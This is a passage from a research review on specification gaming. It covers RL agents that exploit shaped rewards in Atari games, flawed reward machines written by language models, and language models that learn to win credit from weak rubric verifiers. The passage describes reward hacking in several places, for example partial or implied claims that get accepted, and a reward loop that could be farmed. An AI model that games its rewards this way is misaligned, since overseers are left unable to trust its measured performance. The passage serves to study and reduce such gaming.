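In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) added a reward computed from a skier's horizontal distances to the next two flags. The skier stopped between the flags. When they also rewarded speed, the agents reached an average score of −6,530, compared with −23,004 without any guidance.

The agent gamed the distance reward even though it used relations between named objects. However, it was a numerical reward given at every step, not a reward for making a formula true. A reward for "the skier has passed between the flags" would have given the agent nothing for stopping, if its test for "passed" was better than the one GPT-4 Turbo wrote.

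Delfosse and colleagues mainly used relations in the policy. Their agents, called SCoBots, compute relations such as distance and speed from a list of objects. A small neural network learns to choose actions based on these relations, and an algorithm converts the network into a decision tree that people can read. A person can remove objects, relations or actions, or use the relations to define extra rewards.

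The decision tree for Pong showed that the agent positioned its paddle according to the height of the opponent's paddle and largely ignored the ball. This worked because the game makes the opponent follow the ball, so closely that the correlation between their heights was 99.6%. When the researchers made the opponent invisible, the agent's score fell to the level of random play. The same happened to ordinary neural networks that played from images, even though maps of what influenced their decisions had highlighted the ball as well as both paddles. After the researchers removed the opponent from the agent's object list and retrained the agent, it could play whether or not the opponent was visible.

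In Pong, the agent won its points by returning the ball, as the designers intended, so the reward was not at fault here. A formula such as "the ball has passed the opponent" would have rewarded the same policy. Readable relations helped people find a weakness in the policy, but changing the form of the reward would not have removed it.

Kangaroo is closer to specification gaming. A mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey, but agents can earn more points by staying at the bottom and punching monkeys. Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for climbing and for moving along each platform toward the next floor. Agents guided by this reward always completed the level, while unguided SCoBots and ordinary networks did not complete it.

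The added reward may not be the only reason for the improvement. The guided agents also had fewer relations to consider and fewer actions to choose from, and they could not move left or right while pressing the fire button. The researchers had also seen the unwanted behaviour before they wrote the reward, which gave them an advantage that does not depend on the reward being relational.

These agents, too, learned from nearly perfect object data. In a separate test, the researchers made the program miss 5% of objects and added random errors to the positions of the rest. Versions of the agents that kept their neural networks learned about as well as before in every game except Kangaroo. *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (2024) replaces the supplied objects with ones that a neural network has learned to detect. Random errors are a mild test for a reward,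 however, because an agent cannot cause them. Errors that an agent can cause are a more serious problem, such as a cup disappearing from the list whenever it is behind the toaster.

### Reward machines written by language models

In *OCALM*, nobody corrected the rewards before training. *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) added several rounds of checking. A language model, usually GPT-4o, writes a reward machine and its labelling function from a description and a picture of the task. Another model acts as a critic, instructed to look for missing events, missing penalties for lost progress and reward values that would allow reward hacking. A person can replace the critic in any round.

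The researchers list the corrections that people made:

- In a task with a locked door, the machine had no transition for an agent that picks up the key and then drops it.
- In a maze of rooms, the machine gave too few rewards along the way.
- In tasks with a robot arm, the rewards led the agent to grasp an object without carrying it to its destination. A person changed the values and left the events as they were.

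The robot arm's gaming came from the reward values. "Grasped" was a sensible event to reward, and the test for it was sensible too, but the size of its reward made stopping there worthwhile. The list of corrections does not show how many errors remained. For 1,000 generated machines in another environment, a language model's judgement was the only check on correctness.

Creus Castanver and colleagues also state that a machine's extra rewards do not change the best policy if the reward for finishing exceeds everything an agent can collect without finishing, and no loop through the machine's states has a positive total reward. They say that all their machines meet the condition on loops, but the one they print for the robot arm does not appear to meet it.

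| Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| The hand comes near the object | Near | 0.20 |
| The hand grasps the object | Grasped | 0.40 |
| The hand lets go | Start | −0.40 |

Each time the arm approaches, grasps and lets go, it gains 0.20 + 0.40 − 0.40 = 0.20 and returns to the starting state. Completing the task directly earns 2.90 from the machine, so 15 loops earn more, ignoring discounting. The arm could also loop for a while and then finish. This follows from the machine as printed, and the researchers do not report an agent that did it. If letting go led to "near" instead of "start", the loop would earn 0.

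The error remained after the critic's review and a person's adjustments to these rewards, despite the authors' own statement about loops. A short program could have found it by adding up the rewards around each loop, because a reward machine has few states. The case supports the claim that people can find loopholes in explicit rewards before training, but it also shows that they may not look for them.

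Other printed specifications also contain oddities. In a Minecraft-like game, the machine's rewards for stone, iron and diamond are attached to a transition that can occur only for wood. As printed, the machine would reward only wood, yet the agents learned to mine diamonds, so the version used in training was probably different. In another task, the test for entering the goal room checks whether the agent is in the leftmost five columns, and the code still has a comment describing this as an "example check".

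Agents with these reward machines succeeded at tasks where other agents made no progress. Success was judged by the environment's own reward, independently of the machine. But the other agents mostly received only a rare reward for completing the task. An agent that learns nothing has little chance to game its reward, so the experiments show that reward machines help agents learn but don't show whether they reduce gaming.

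### Wrong marks and wrong criteria

The most detailed measurements of gaming come from rewards for written answers. A rubric is a list of criteria for one question, such as "lists at least three symptoms", each with a weight. A language model called the verifier marks each criterion as met or not met. If all the weights are positive, the reward is

R = Σ wₖgₖ / Σ wₖ,

where wₖ is the weight of criterion k and gₖ is 1 if the verifier marks it as met and 0 otherwise. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, an answer that meets only the first and last criteria earns 4/6, or about 0.67.

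In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on medical and scientific questions. They used a weak verifier, GPT-4o mini, in some runs and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, in others. Three stronger models later marked the same answers against the same criteria. Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the verifier had newly marked as met and calculated the weighted share that all three models rejected.

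| Subject | Verifier | Agreement with the three models before training | New credits that all three rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o mini | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| Science | GPT-4o mini | 75.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

A verifier that is right about most criteria before training can therefore be wrong about most of the new credits it gives later. The share of wrong credits may have risen partly because real improvement had slowed, leaving fewer correct credits to add. But with the weak verifier, answers also stopped improving on HealthBench, a separate medical test with criteria written by physicians, where the score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200 and then fell to 0.277. With the strong verifier, it reached 0.316. Larger models with 14 and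 32 billion parameters exploited the weak verifier at similar rates.

The researchers sorted 53,447 cases of wrongly given credit by cause. In 36.0%, the criterion had several parts and the verifier accepted an answer that met only some of them. In 34.6%, the verifier gave credit for something the answer only implied. In 29.4%, it accepted a related idea or the right general topic in place of the exact claim. The proportions were almost the same for both verifiers, although the weak one made about seven times as many of these mistakes.

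Logic could help with some of these errors. Most of the partly met criteria had the form "A and B". The verifier had instructions to require every part but did not always follow them. If the rubric listed A and B separately, a program could compute the "and" without error. In the best case, this would remove the 36.0%, though the verifier could still be wrong about A or B alone. The other 64% are mistakes about what an answer says, which a formula cannot correct.

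Mahmoud and colleagues also studied cases where the verifier is mostly right but the criteria are badly chosen. They compared the original model with the medical model trained using the strong verifier. Judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

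The rubrics help explain why, since 90.2% of their weight went to criteria that reward an answer for containing something and 8.6% to criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content. During training, answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. Listing what an answer should mention is easier than listing all the ways it could go wrong, and a formula about cups similarly omits the vase.

The size of this effect is less certain. The judges without a rubric were instructed to count false claims and to prefer a short accurate answer to a longer one with several errors, which may have favoured the original model. The trained model's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points on HealthBench questions, compared with 1.02 on the researchers' own questions. Each set-up had only one training run, and all the judges were language models. On a separate set of answers marked by human experts, the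 three judges' agreement with the experts scored about 80 out of 100, compared with about 75 for GPT-4o mini.

The two kinds of failure correspond fairly well to the division between predicates and formulas. A wrongly credited criterion is like a ground atom that the labelling function falsely marks as true, while a missing criterion is like a condition that the formula leaves out. Better verification reduced the first problem and part of the second, but it did not make up for what the rubrics omitted. With the strong verifier, overall quality fell about half as much in medicine, and even less in science.

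The comparison has limits because a rubric, unlike a first-order formula, has no quantifiers over a shared list of objects. A rubric also adds up points, so an answer can make up for a missing criterion by meeting others. A formula that joined all the criteria with "and" would prevent this, but the trained model met only about 43% of the weighted criteria, so it would almost never have earned a reward. Many criteria also contain logic of their own, such as "at least three", so the boundary between the predicates and the formula depends on the rubric's wording.

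*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) aims to reduce gaming by replacing the verifier's judgement with a fixed program wherever a criterion allows it, and otherwise showing the verifier only the information it needs. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step so that a model cannot rely on a simple template. Dropout makes the existing criteria harder to exploit but cannot add missing ones. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deliberately gives the verifier known biases so that researchers can study how models begin to exploit them.

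### What a fair comparison would need

The training that Helff and colleagues ran with and without renamed objects remains the closest thing to a controlled experiment. But both of its rewards were relational, so it measured the benefit of only one property of relational rewards.

A broader test would have to separate the form of the reward from the quality of its predicates. The cleaning gridworld has a known exploit and a hidden measure of success, so it would be a convenient place to start. Researchers could train agents on four rewards:

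| | A rug makes a cell count as clean | Only removing the dirt makes a cell count as clean |
|---|---|---|
| Points for each clean cell | Reward 1 | Reward 2 |
| Reward only when every cell is clean | Reward 3 | Reward 4 |

If agents game rewards 1 and 3 equally often and rarely game the others, the predicate matters and the formula does not. If they game reward 3 less often than reward 1, the formula may help even with a bad predicate. But reward 3 is sparser, so agents trained on it might lay fewer rugs only because they have learned less. The researchers would have to compare agents that collect a similar share of their available reward, training them longer if necessary.

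The rewards should also come from several authors who do not know the exploits in advance. Otherwise the result could depend on one person's skill, or on one attempt by a language model, as in Freeway. The experiment would also need far more runs than these studies used. Kaufmann and colleagues had three for each reward, and Mahmoud and colleagues had one. If agents gamed one reward in half of all runs and the other in a quarter, researchers would need about 58 runs for each reward to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.
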